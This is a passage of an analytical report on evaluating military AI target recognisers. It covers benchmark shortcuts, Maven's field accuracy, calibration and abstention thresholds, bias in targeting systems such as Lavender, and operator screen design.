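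Overall accuracy means little when targets are rare. At the original setting, the recogniser handles 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a developer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because 980 of the vehicles are not launchers. An evaluator needs the detection rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of the base rate.

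In a military convoy of 1,000 vehicles, 500 of them launchers, the recogniser at its original setting flags 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so about 95% of the vehicles it flags are launchers. An operator who learned to trust the recogniser while searching the convoy will trust it far too much when searching the road.

### Near-perfect scores in the laboratory

Most published tests of radar recognisers use MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, developers train a recogniser on images from one viewing angle and test it on images from an angle two degrees away. Neural networks now score about 99% on this test. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes harder tests, called extended operating conditions, which change the angle more, use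 different versions of a vehicle or move parts such as the turret. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares recognisers under both kinds of test and points out weaknesses in MSTAR.

A network can score well without using the vehicle in the image. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR and got 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still gave the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Something in the ground differed between vehicle types, but the details of the collection that might explain it are not public. Researchers first reported the problem in 2004.

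A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya's network scored 90.8% on its standard test, and 63.3% with the vehicles removed. For the set's official test of new surroundings, Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on a factory, an urban area and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background that had helped the network in familiar scenes was causing errors in new ones.

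This is a severe test, and a recogniser trained in many kinds of place should lose less. But the ATRNet-STAR paper reports between 12.9% and 33.6% for comparable networks on the same test, so the result is not specific to one network. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's scores almost exactly on the standard tests, but scored four to six points higher with the vehicles removed. It was therefore relying more on the background, which the standard scores did not reveal. An evaluator can ask a developer for the same check, which takes two extra training runs per test.

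Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle, because a vehicle's radar image and shadow change with how steeply the radar looks down. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks at some angles and tested them at both those angles and others, keeping the amount of training data the same. At the angles used in training, accuracy was mostly above 70% and reached 89%. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same amount of data over more angles did not help.

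Dougherty sorted the conditions that affect a radar recogniser into those of the sensor, the surroundings and the target. Target conditions include a vehicle's age, damage and camouflage, which the other side controls. Dougherty warned that a recogniser may also fail in seemingly harmless conditions if its training data did not include them.

### What Maven's field figures measure

The public figures for Maven are mostly second-hand and come from Manson's book and reporting for Bloomberg. Bloomberg's 2024 figures appear in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* and in a news report on Nordot. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book. An early, more favourable figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One. The table lists these figures alongside Shaya's results.

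| Result | Where and on what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% correct | Ten military vehicles in MSTAR, standard test | Shaya's own test, 2026 |
| 22.8% correct | 40 civilian vehicles in new scenes | Shaya's own test, 2026 |
| About 80% accuracy | People, vehicles and buildings, a week into combat trials | Defense One, through Trajectory Magazine; tester not named |
| More than half of detections wrong | Drone video in Somalia, after deployment in 2017 | Manson's book, through Kraus; tester not named |
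| 70%, falling to 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | Manson's book, through *Point, click, destroy*; tester and date not given |
| About 60%, falling to 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Tanks, in several kinds of imagery | Bloomberg, 2024, through Nordot; tester and test date not given |
| Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Ukraine, long after deployment there | Manson's book, through *Point, click, destroy*; tester and date not given |

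The gap between 99% and 60% is partly due to a difference in the tasks. Every MSTAR image has one vehicle at its centre, always one of ten known types, so the network only has to identify which type it is. Maven's software also has to determine whether any vehicles are present and find them, across whole landscapes and several kinds of sensor.

The 60% figure also leaves out the false alarm rate. If it means that the software found 60% of the tanks, it doesn't show how many of the software's flags were tanks. The two early figures may conflict for the same reason. Software that finds 80% of the people and vehicles in a video can still be wrong in more than half of its detections if it also flags many rocks and trees. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan in 2018.

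The drops in performance in the Philippines and in snow are easier to interpret, because each comes from comparing the same programme's software in different conditions. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* attributes the weakness outside deserts to training data that came mostly from deserts. In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software did badly on snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that US teams responded by gathering more satellite images and having the algorithms retrained overnight. Retraining was sensible, but earlier test results do not automatically apply to a retrained algorithm.

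Later accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven Smart System's performance had improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gave no figure. The recogniser's accuracy may now be far above 60%, but outsiders cannot tell how far or in which conditions.

Despite the comparison with soldiers, a recogniser can sometimes outperform a person. *Point, click, destroy* describes a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. The Maven team's software detected the shepherd in the same video in under a second. A recogniser with many false alarms may still be useful for warning that a person is present, because a false warning usually requires only another look.

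A correct detection can also contribute to a wrongful attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home, according to a survivor who lost an arm. Two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. An accuracy test would count the detection as correct because there was a vehicle.

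### Reliable, predictable and understandable

A recogniser is reliable if its labels are usually right on images of the kind its testers used. It is predictable if someone can say in advance how it will handle a particular case, such as this truck on this road in this light. It is understandable if the operator can tell why it gave the truck that label.

A recogniser can have one of these properties without the others. Software that is right 95% of the time may make its errors in no visible pattern, so operators cannot tell which candidates to doubt. Software that always misses vehicles under snow is unreliable in winter but predictable, so a commander can plan for the gap. Software that is often wrong can still let the operator check its reasons. If it highlights a long shape on a truck's bed as its reason for the label "missile launcher", the operator can zoom in and see that the shape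 is bales of hay.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has studied predictability and understandability in weapons. Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) starts from the principle that AI should do what people expect, for intelligible reasons, and asks how predictable and understandable a system must be for a given use. When the study came out, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) said that the meaning of both words was still significantly ambiguous. Discussions of "transparency" still use them alongside reliability, and *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that people understand "transparency" in various ways. When a requirement uses any of these words, an evaluator should ask which test would show that a system had failed to meet it.

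UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that the quality, availability and biases of data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Both warnings fit Shaya's results, in which the same network was nearly perfect in one set of scenes and usually wrong in another. A recogniser's predictability therefore depends on the conditions, so a certificate that omits them has little value.

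*AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026) considers whether an AI process can legally count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Good average performance does not settle the question, because the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets applies to each attack. An explanation does not settle it either, because the reason for a label may be clear but still bad.

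Explanations of a recogniser's answers can be very useful to testers. Shaya describes a 2018 study of a network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. The researchers mapped which parts of each image had influenced its answers and found that the network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicle types. An operator with seconds to decide may not be able to interpret such a map, and would probably find a short list of the recogniser's known failures more useful.

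### When the recogniser should withhold a label

The truck's raw score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that it is a missile launcher only if the recogniser is calibrated, meaning that labels given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and so on for other levels. A tester can check this by collecting many labels with about the same stated confidence and counting how many were right. If the proportion that were right differs from the stated confidence, developers can often rescale the scores to match the test results.

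Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. The imaginary recogniser's flags were right 95% of the time over the convoy but only 27% of the time over the road. If testers had calibrated its confidence scores on the convoy, the screen would still show about 95% for a typical candidate on the road.

A recogniser can also abstain, giving no label when it is too likely to be wrong. The system can still show the image to an analyst, who then has no label to follow.

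A system should abstain when labelling would do more harm on average than abstaining. Let L be the loss from a wrong label, d the loss from an abstention, and p the probability that the label is wrong. Labelling has an expected loss of p × L, so the system should label only when p is below d/L. If a wrong label is 100 times as harmful as an abstention, p must be below 1%, which means the system's calibrated confidence must be above 99%. The truck, at 83%, would reach the analyst without a label.

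Nobody can measure exactly how bad a civilian's death is, but the rule still requires designers to state how much worse they consider a wrong label than a delay. The answer depends on the label and the place. Calling a hay truck a launcher is usually worse than calling a launcher a hay truck. Manson was told that US forces would probably accept more risk from AI at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. This assumes that civilian ships have left the area.

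How confident the system must be before it labels an object depends partly on how many wrong labels operators catch. If they catch nine in ten, the expected harm from each wrong label falls to a tenth, and the system needs only 90% confidence, but if they catch one in ten, it still needs almost 99%. The designer therefore has to measure how many errors operators catch with this system, at the pace they will work in practice. A lower threshold also gives operators more wrong labels to catch, which may make their checking worse.

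Testers who check 300 labels above the cutoff and find no errors can be only about 95% confident that the recogniser meets a 99% standard, meaning an error rate below 1%. This holds only if the 300 cases are independent. Shaya points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so 300 frames of the same truck come closer to one test than to 300.

None of this protects against errors on objects missing from the recogniser's library. A calibration test covers only objects like those in the test, and the score shows only which type in the library fits best. It may give no sign that none of them fits. A new kind of farm vehicle that looks more like a launcher than like anything else in the library may therefore get a high score for "launcher".

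Shaya's last experiment shows how often this kind of gap produces a wrong label. The network trained on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on another 10 types at only one of them. Shaya then tested it at the angle where those 10 types were missing. With the two angles 45 degrees apart, it identified the 10 types correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user could easily have thought that it worked at that angle.

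Shaya calls these mistakes confident identifications, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, so it does not show how many of the wrong labels would have passed a 99% cutoff. It does show that the recogniser can mislabel a target missing from its library as a known vehicle, and an evaluator should not assume that a low score will reveal the error.

Shaya's remedy uses the viewing angle rather than the score. The system can usually determine the angle from which it took an image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest one in the library for each candidate vehicle type. If the gap is large, it passes the image to an analyst. The same approach works for other facts that the system can establish without recognising the object, such as the season, the region and the type of sensor. It does not work for a new vehicle in a familiar place, so an operator still needs evidence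 beyond the label.

### Writing down the operating conditions

A statement of operating conditions sets out where the test results apply. The people who approve the system, and those who use it, should have it before the first mission. It should contain:

- **The sensor and software versions.** Dougherty describes a programme that changed its sensor between development and production, then found that the recogniser worked less well with the new one.
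- **The viewing conditions.** These include the range of angles and distances, the image resolution, the light and the weather.
- **The places and seasons.** "Rural" is too vague, because it could mean dry fields in August or the same fields under snow.
- **The objects in the library.** The list should cover civilian vehicles as well as targets, and the versions, damage and camouflage that the tests included.
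- **The results at the threshold in use.** The detection rate and false alarm rate should appear together, with the base rate behind any claim about how many candidates are right. Separate results for each place and kind of object can reveal unequal errors that an average hides.
- **The confidence needed for a label.** The statement should give the costs assumed for a wrong label and an abstention, and the evidence that the scores are calibrated.
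- **The test itself.** Readers need to know who ran it, when, on how many independent cases, and whether the developers had seen the data.
- **The known failures and the events that require a new test.** A new region, sensor or software version should be on that list.

The statement for the recogniser that flagged the truck might include the conditions in which testers had checked it: daylight, dry roads, the months from April to September, and viewing angles of 30 to 45 degrees. It might also note that the tests included no loaded farm vehicles. An operator who had read that would check more carefully when a long shape appeared on a truck in harvest season.

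The system should compare each image with this statement automatically, since an operator under pressure will not remember every limit. If an image was taken from 60 degrees or in January, the system can use its own records to detect that it is outside the tested conditions. Other conditions have to be checked from the image itself. Software can measure how much it differs from the training images, and so may detect snow, smoke or a dirty lens. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship. The image checks also need to be tested, including on objects that look familiar but are not in the library.

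Some changes show up only over many images. If the recogniser normally flags five vehicles a day on a road and suddenly flags 50, a convoy may be passing or snow may be causing false detections. If operators start rejecting twice as many candidates, the surroundings may have changed. A steady rejection rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because operators may be confirming whatever the recogniser flags. Someone therefore has to check a sample of candidates, and of images in which the recogniser flagged nothing, against independent evidence.

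When the system detects conditions it has not been tested in, it should stop giving labels and confidence scores for the affected images and state the reason, for example "no tests in snow". A warning beside a label that still reads "missile launcher, 97%" leaves the operator with a number that nobody has reason to trust. The system should also alert someone with the authority to suspend the recogniser in that area. If engineers retrain the recogniser to cope with snow, the labels should stay off in that area until testers have checked the new version on snow images that were not used in training.

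## Checking whom and what the recogniser misidentifies more often

A recogniser can pass its tests in every season and still make most of its mistakes on the same kinds of people. This pattern appears only when someone compares many results by place and group.

Bruun and Bo study the problem at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which held a workshop on it with 15 experts in February 2025. SIPRI's subsequent report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, defines bias as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. This definition excludes deliberate inclinations, such as building a weapon to look for one model of tank.

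Bias of this kind can harm civilians by causing a system to mistake them for fighters or fail to detect them. If the recogniser finds a missile launcher but misses a man in a wheelchair beside it, the commander will underestimate the harm that an attack would do.

### Five decisions that let bias in

Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, argue that bias comes from data, technical choices and the way people use a system. Public debate tends to blame the data. An evaluator can turn Bode and Bhila's account into questions about five decisions: what data to collect, how to label it, what to treat as the sign of a fighter, where to set the threshold, and where to use the system.

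A recogniser may fail to detect people in wheelchairs if its developers collect no images of them. Surrender is harder to cover because it is rare, so even a large archive of combat video holds few examples. In one of the workshop's hypothetical cases, developers had trained a weapon to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and that the weapon might attack anyone who surrendered with another gesture.

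Labels can record an annotator's guess as fact. Suppose annotators mark every group of young men with rifles as fighters. Some of those men may be hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, and an annotator who has never visited the region can't tell. Any later test that uses the same labels will count the recogniser as correct when it repeats the guess.

No image or phone record shows directly that someone is a combatant, so developers rely on proxies, which are measurable traits that combatants tend to have. SIPRI gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which fighters may use to avoid surveillance but which most people in some communities also use. Software can also find proxies that no designer chose. Militaries relied on proxies before AI, and SIPRI (2024) cites research on some that assumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Buildings can be misidentified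 in the same way, since a recogniser that uses movement around a building as a sign of a command post may mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

Lowering the threshold adds errors unevenly. Suppose that civilian trucks mostly score below 0.3 for "fighters' vehicle" in one region but around 0.7 in another. If a commander lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the system will wrongly flag few additional trucks in the first region but many in the second.

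Where a system is used matters because developers build it with certain people in mind. Bode and Bhila point out that Maven began as a tool to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State. The population can also change while a system stays in the same place. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict, so software that estimates civilian harm from prewar data may be wrong about who is there and how fast they can leave.

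### Two regions and one average

Suppose testers run the recogniser on 1,000 civilian vehicles in each of two regions. In the north, where fighters drive military trucks, it wrongly flags 20 civilian vehicles, a false alarm rate of 2%. In the south, where civilians drive the same pickup trucks as fighters, it wrongly flags 80, or 8%. The developer pools the results and reports 100 false alarms among 2,000 vehicles, or 5%. This combined rate hides that the recogniser is four times as likely to flag a civilian vehicle in the south as in the north.

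The average also depends on where the testers gathered their data. If 1,900 of the vehicles had come from the north and only 100 from the south, the same recogniser would have raised about 46 false alarms. The developer could then have reported a false alarm rate of 2.3%, although the risk to drivers in the south would have been the same.

Suppose each region also has 20 fighters' vehicles, and the recogniser finds 18 of them in each. In the north, 18 of its 38 flags are right, or 47%. In the south, 18 of 98 are right, or 18%. An operator who transfers from north to south sees the same screen and labels, but should trust the labels much less.

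Reporting the regions separately helps only if the testers have enough cases from each. If they check only 50 civilian vehicles in the south, they have about a 1 in 12 chance of seeing no more than one false alarm. They would then report a rate of 2% or less and conclude that the regions are alike.

More training images may not reduce the difference in error rates, because the extra errors come from using a vehicle as a proxy for its driver. If a farmer and a fighter drive the same model of pickup, a recogniser that identifies the model perfectly still cannot distinguish the farmer from the fighter.

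### When confirmations become training labels

Developers need fresh labels, and operators produce one each time they confirm a candidate. If developers retrain the recogniser on those labels, each misidentification that an operator confirmed teaches it to repeat the mistake. Bode and Bhila describe a system that keeps identifying people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood as threats, and comes to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat.

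The loop also makes the measure of success unreliable. The table is based on the 98 flags from the south, 18 right and 80 wrong, and on the assumption that operators confirm all 18 right ones. "Apparent accuracy" is the share of flags that operators confirmed.

| Wrong flags that operators catch | Flags confirmed | Apparent accuracy | New training labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 26 | 27% | 31% |
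| Half | 58 | 59% | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 92% | 80% |
| None | 98 | 100% | 82% |

The true figure is 18% in every row, but the recogniser appears to perform best when operators check its output the least. If a developer retrains it on the operators' confirmations in that case, it learns mostly from errors.

Developers can break the loop by keeping confirmations out of the training data until someone has verified them against independent evidence. Bode and Bhila note that some research suggests people pick up a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system, so switching the recogniser off may not be enough.

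### What militaries have found and what others have inferred

Much of the writing on bias in military AI is based on civilian systems or imagined cases. SIPRI drew on published literature, five interviews and the workshop's hypothetical scenarios. Bode and Bhila cite the well-known finding that recognition software misidentifies darker-skinned people more often, but not as a measurement of a military system. Neither work gives an error rate by ethnicity, sex or disability for a recogniser in military service. The finding about skin tone is a good reason to test a military recogniser, but it can't replace the test results, because it may matter a great deal for software that matches faces and hardly at all for software that finds trucks from the air.

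The evidence from military systems is thinner, and mostly concerns places, languages and phones. Maven's software became less accurate when it was used outside the desert. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems. Two former senior military leaders described an internal audit which found that some software for processing Arabic failed to understand key slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit.

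In the Washington Post investigation, a soldier also described a formula for estimating how many people remained near some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. The count left out children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or out of power. SIPRI's report mentions phone activity as a proxy that could miss civilians.

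### Lavender

The best-known case is Lavender, a decision support system that scores people from surveillance data. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for them in everyone else. Sources for the Washington Post also described a scoring system, and said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address could raise a person's score. People who flee their homes in a war often change both their phone and their address.

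Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examines a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science in Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool that used "positive unlabeled learning", and Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. In this method, developers label some people as suspected militants, and the software looks for unlabelled people who resemble them. The developers do not need a set of confirmed civilians, so the software may never learn to distinguish a militant's cousin from a militant. Human Rights Watch objects that the method creates a presumption against anyone who resembles a suspect, even though the law presumes people to be civilians.

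The result depends heavily on whom the developers label as operatives. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The source thought this made the system more likely to select other civilians, whose communication patterns are similar. A senior officer said that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets. When the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence staff. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

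About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The sources said the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 selections, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, even though its false alarm rate was below 0.2% in a population of 2.3 million. The real number may have been higher, because staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which can be broader than membership of its armed wing, and because a sample taken at one threshold does not show how many errors a lower one would produce.

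For suspected junior militants, the sources said, the only required check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target. This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The army often bombed these targets at home with their families. Two sources said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a strike on a wrongly marked man could kill a household with no militant in it.

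### The denials and the dispute over seconds

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a reply published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the military adds that nobody may identify a target from Lavender alone (IDF, 2024). It also calls "completely false" the claims that its tools select targets autonomously and that it uses them in ways inconsistent with international law.

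The denial about prediction appears to conflict with the 2023 presentation, in which one of the military's officers described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The denial about procedure could be accurate without answering the allegation, because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they actually did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, reconciles the two accounts this way and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. A former military lawyer who replied to the essay criticised its reliance on press reports with unnamed sources.

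The Washington Post later reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. At the start of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. But a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

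Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite that investigation when they call reports that decisions were made within seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. The evidence only partly supports them. It suggests that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but checking that a target is male takes no longer than that. Practice probably varied by unit, week and the target's rank, and no public record shows how many people died after each kind of check.

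Elliott also argues from the pace of the bombing, which shows haste but does not confirm the 20-second checks. Israel struck 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour, with perhaps ten lawyers on duty. If the lawyers shared the work evenly, each would have had nearly 17 minutes per target. According to +972 Magazine's chronology, those strikes also came before the army approved Lavender's lists.

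A longer check would not necessarily have caught the mistakes about who was carrying a phone. An analyst could study the same records for five hours without discovering that the phone had passed to someone else, while a recent photograph of the person carrying it might show this in a minute.

### When a biased error breaks the law

No rule of humanitarian law explicitly mentions bias. In SIPRI's analysis, a system that mistakes civilians for fighters can lead its users to breach the principle of distinction, and one that overlooks civilians can lead them to breach proportionality. The legal outcome depends largely on whether the military could reasonably have foreseen the error. A negligent failure to take precautions may be a violation even without intent to harm.

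Test results have legal weight because a military that has measured an 8% false alarm rate in the south cannot claim that the next false alarm there was unforeseeable. If it never measured the rate, it may have to explain why it didn't.

Lawyers disagree about whether militaries may use age, sex or behaviour as proxies for a person's status. Some hold that a general profile of this kind cannot satisfy the duty to judge each person's status in context. Others reply that the law leaves militaries broad discretion over target profiles. SIPRI's limit rules out unreasonable criteria that produce foreseeable and systematic errors. That would include checking only that a target is male, if the reports of this practice are right.

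Humanitarian law forbids "adverse distinction" on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Bode and Bhila apply this ban to biased targeting systems. SIPRI considers this unsettled because states have not agreed that the ban governs attacks, though it clearly protects people a party already holds, such as prisoners of war. Even if it doesn't govern attacks, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians arguably requires militaries to prevent discriminatory effects.

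### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the statement of operating conditions to give error rates by region and group, so that a commander in the south sees a rate of 8% rather than 5%. But calculating these rates requires knowing which vehicles were civilian, and few people can find this out in war. Investigators may never reach the site of a strike, and the cases they examine are not a random sample. Breaking results down by ethnicity or disability also requires recording those traits. SIPRI warns that collecting data that represent a local population well may require more surveillance of it.

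Labellers from outside the programme can help if they know the region and do not see the recogniser's answer first. They may recognise a wedding party that an annotator abroad would mark as a column of fighters. Where they disagree, the image should be labelled "unknown". But secrecy restricts who may see the images, and no labeller can tell from an aerial image what a driver intends. Buyers can at least demand to inspect the training data. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without that access, though companies may treat the data as a trade secret.

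Equal error rates are a poor goal on their own. A developer could raise the threshold in the south until the false alarm rate there fell from 8% to the north's 2%, but the recogniser would then miss more fighters. Lowering the threshold in the north until its rate rose to 8% would also make the rates equal, but it would put more civilians at risk. Even at 2% in both regions, the recogniser would flag 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, and equal rates would not make it lawful to attack any of them.

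Some uses are better excluded altogether. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature. For decision support systems, the report relies on users having the time and sources to cross-check each recommendation. By that reasoning, the recogniser in the south could keep flagging missile launchers but should stop labelling pickups as fighters' vehicles. It could report "pickup truck" and leave people with other evidence to judge who is driving.

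## Designing the screen and the choice to confirm, reject or ask for more

Even when a recogniser reports only a label such as "pickup truck", the way the screen presents it affects the operator's answer. The designer decides what the operator sees first, when the label appears, how to show the recogniser's confidence, what each answer does and what happens if nobody answers. A few studies of these choices used soldiers, military operators or simulated drones, but in most recent research on AI advice, volunteers judged things like used cars, puzzles or criminal cases. The volunteers' mistakes show which faults to look for in a targeting screen, but not how often trained operators would make the same mistakes.

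### What the operator sees first

A screen can first show the operator the whole scene, the scene with a box round a detected truck, or a close crop of the truck. The box saves the operator from having to search for the truck. In late 1997, operators aboard the US Air Force's E-8C surveillance aircraft tried a radar recogniser designed to detect mobile missile launchers. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues collected questionnaires from four of them for *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration* (1998). All four found the recogniser's output useful, and two said that the boxes helped them find real and potential targets quickly.

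A box also draws attention away from everything outside it, and a close crop removes the surroundings. An operator who sees only the truck cannot notice the barn it came from or the people walking beside it. This fault shows in use when operators can describe the candidate but not what was next to it.

The safer opening view is the whole scene with a thin marker that the operator can switch off. The E-8C operators asked for the recogniser's output to be optional, and Riegler and colleagues recommended a simple on/off control. The switch lets an operator look at the truck without a box across it. The marker should come back on for each new candidate, or an operator who hides it once may overlook later candidates.

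The colour used to mark a target can bias the operator's decision. Riegler and colleagues proposed one colour scheme for every workstation, with red for information that needs immediate attention, although red text was hard to read over grey radar images. A red box also suggests danger before anyone has judged the object. Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues (2019), at the US Army Research Laboratory, thought yellow might work better and recommended highlighting the target itself instead of drawing a box round it. But a tint over the truck could hide the bales on its bed, which makes the off switch more important.

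The operator also needs to know how old the image is. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) reviewed lessons from trials of systems that detect and track small drones. Operators benefited from visible signs of how recent the data were, such as a halo that fades as a track ages. After an interruption, a small timeline for each track helped them work out what had happened. A replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds helped them pick up a track again after something had hidden the drone.

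An older design, in *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation* (Cummings, Marquez and Visser, 2007), also relied on replay. It was a screen for a US Army drone whose two operators the designers hoped to replace with one. When the infrared camera detected a flash that might be gunfire, a window would open with a recording, a timeline and a log of earlier events, so the operator could finish another task before replaying the flash. Cummings and colleagues did not test the design, but the idea also suits the truck, because a recording may show someone loading it with hay just before the recogniser flagged it.

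### When the label appears

If the label appears with the image, the operator can work faster and benefits whenever the label is right. But the operator may also anchor on the label, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. The alternative is to show the label only after the operator has judged the image.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared people who judged a case before seeing an AI's assessment with people who saw the assessment first. They asked 150 volunteers in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and judge how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. When it was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first judged accurately, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.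 Those who saw the assessment first did better when it was right, with 63.2% getting both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

Most of the protection from judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. At that step, only 43.2% of them answered accurately, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts can be influenced in the same way. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, participants moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, and its influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

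A designer who collects the operator's first judgment but then lets the label overwrite it loses most of the benefit. The system should keep both the first answer and the final one, as Kahn and colleagues did when they had participants identify an object, see advice and then confirm or revise. If the operator first answers "farm truck" and changes to "missile launcher" after seeing the label, the system can require a second look before the candidate target moves to the next stage. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments produces more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. For targeting, a cautious way to combine them is to stop when they disagree.

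Researchers call steps that make people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people who enjoy effortful thinking gained most. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people reject more of the correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the strictest designs also tend to annoy people. If operators must enter their own answer before they see the system's label, annoyed ones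 may enter "vehicle" every time just to reveal it, which an evaluator can spot in those first answers.

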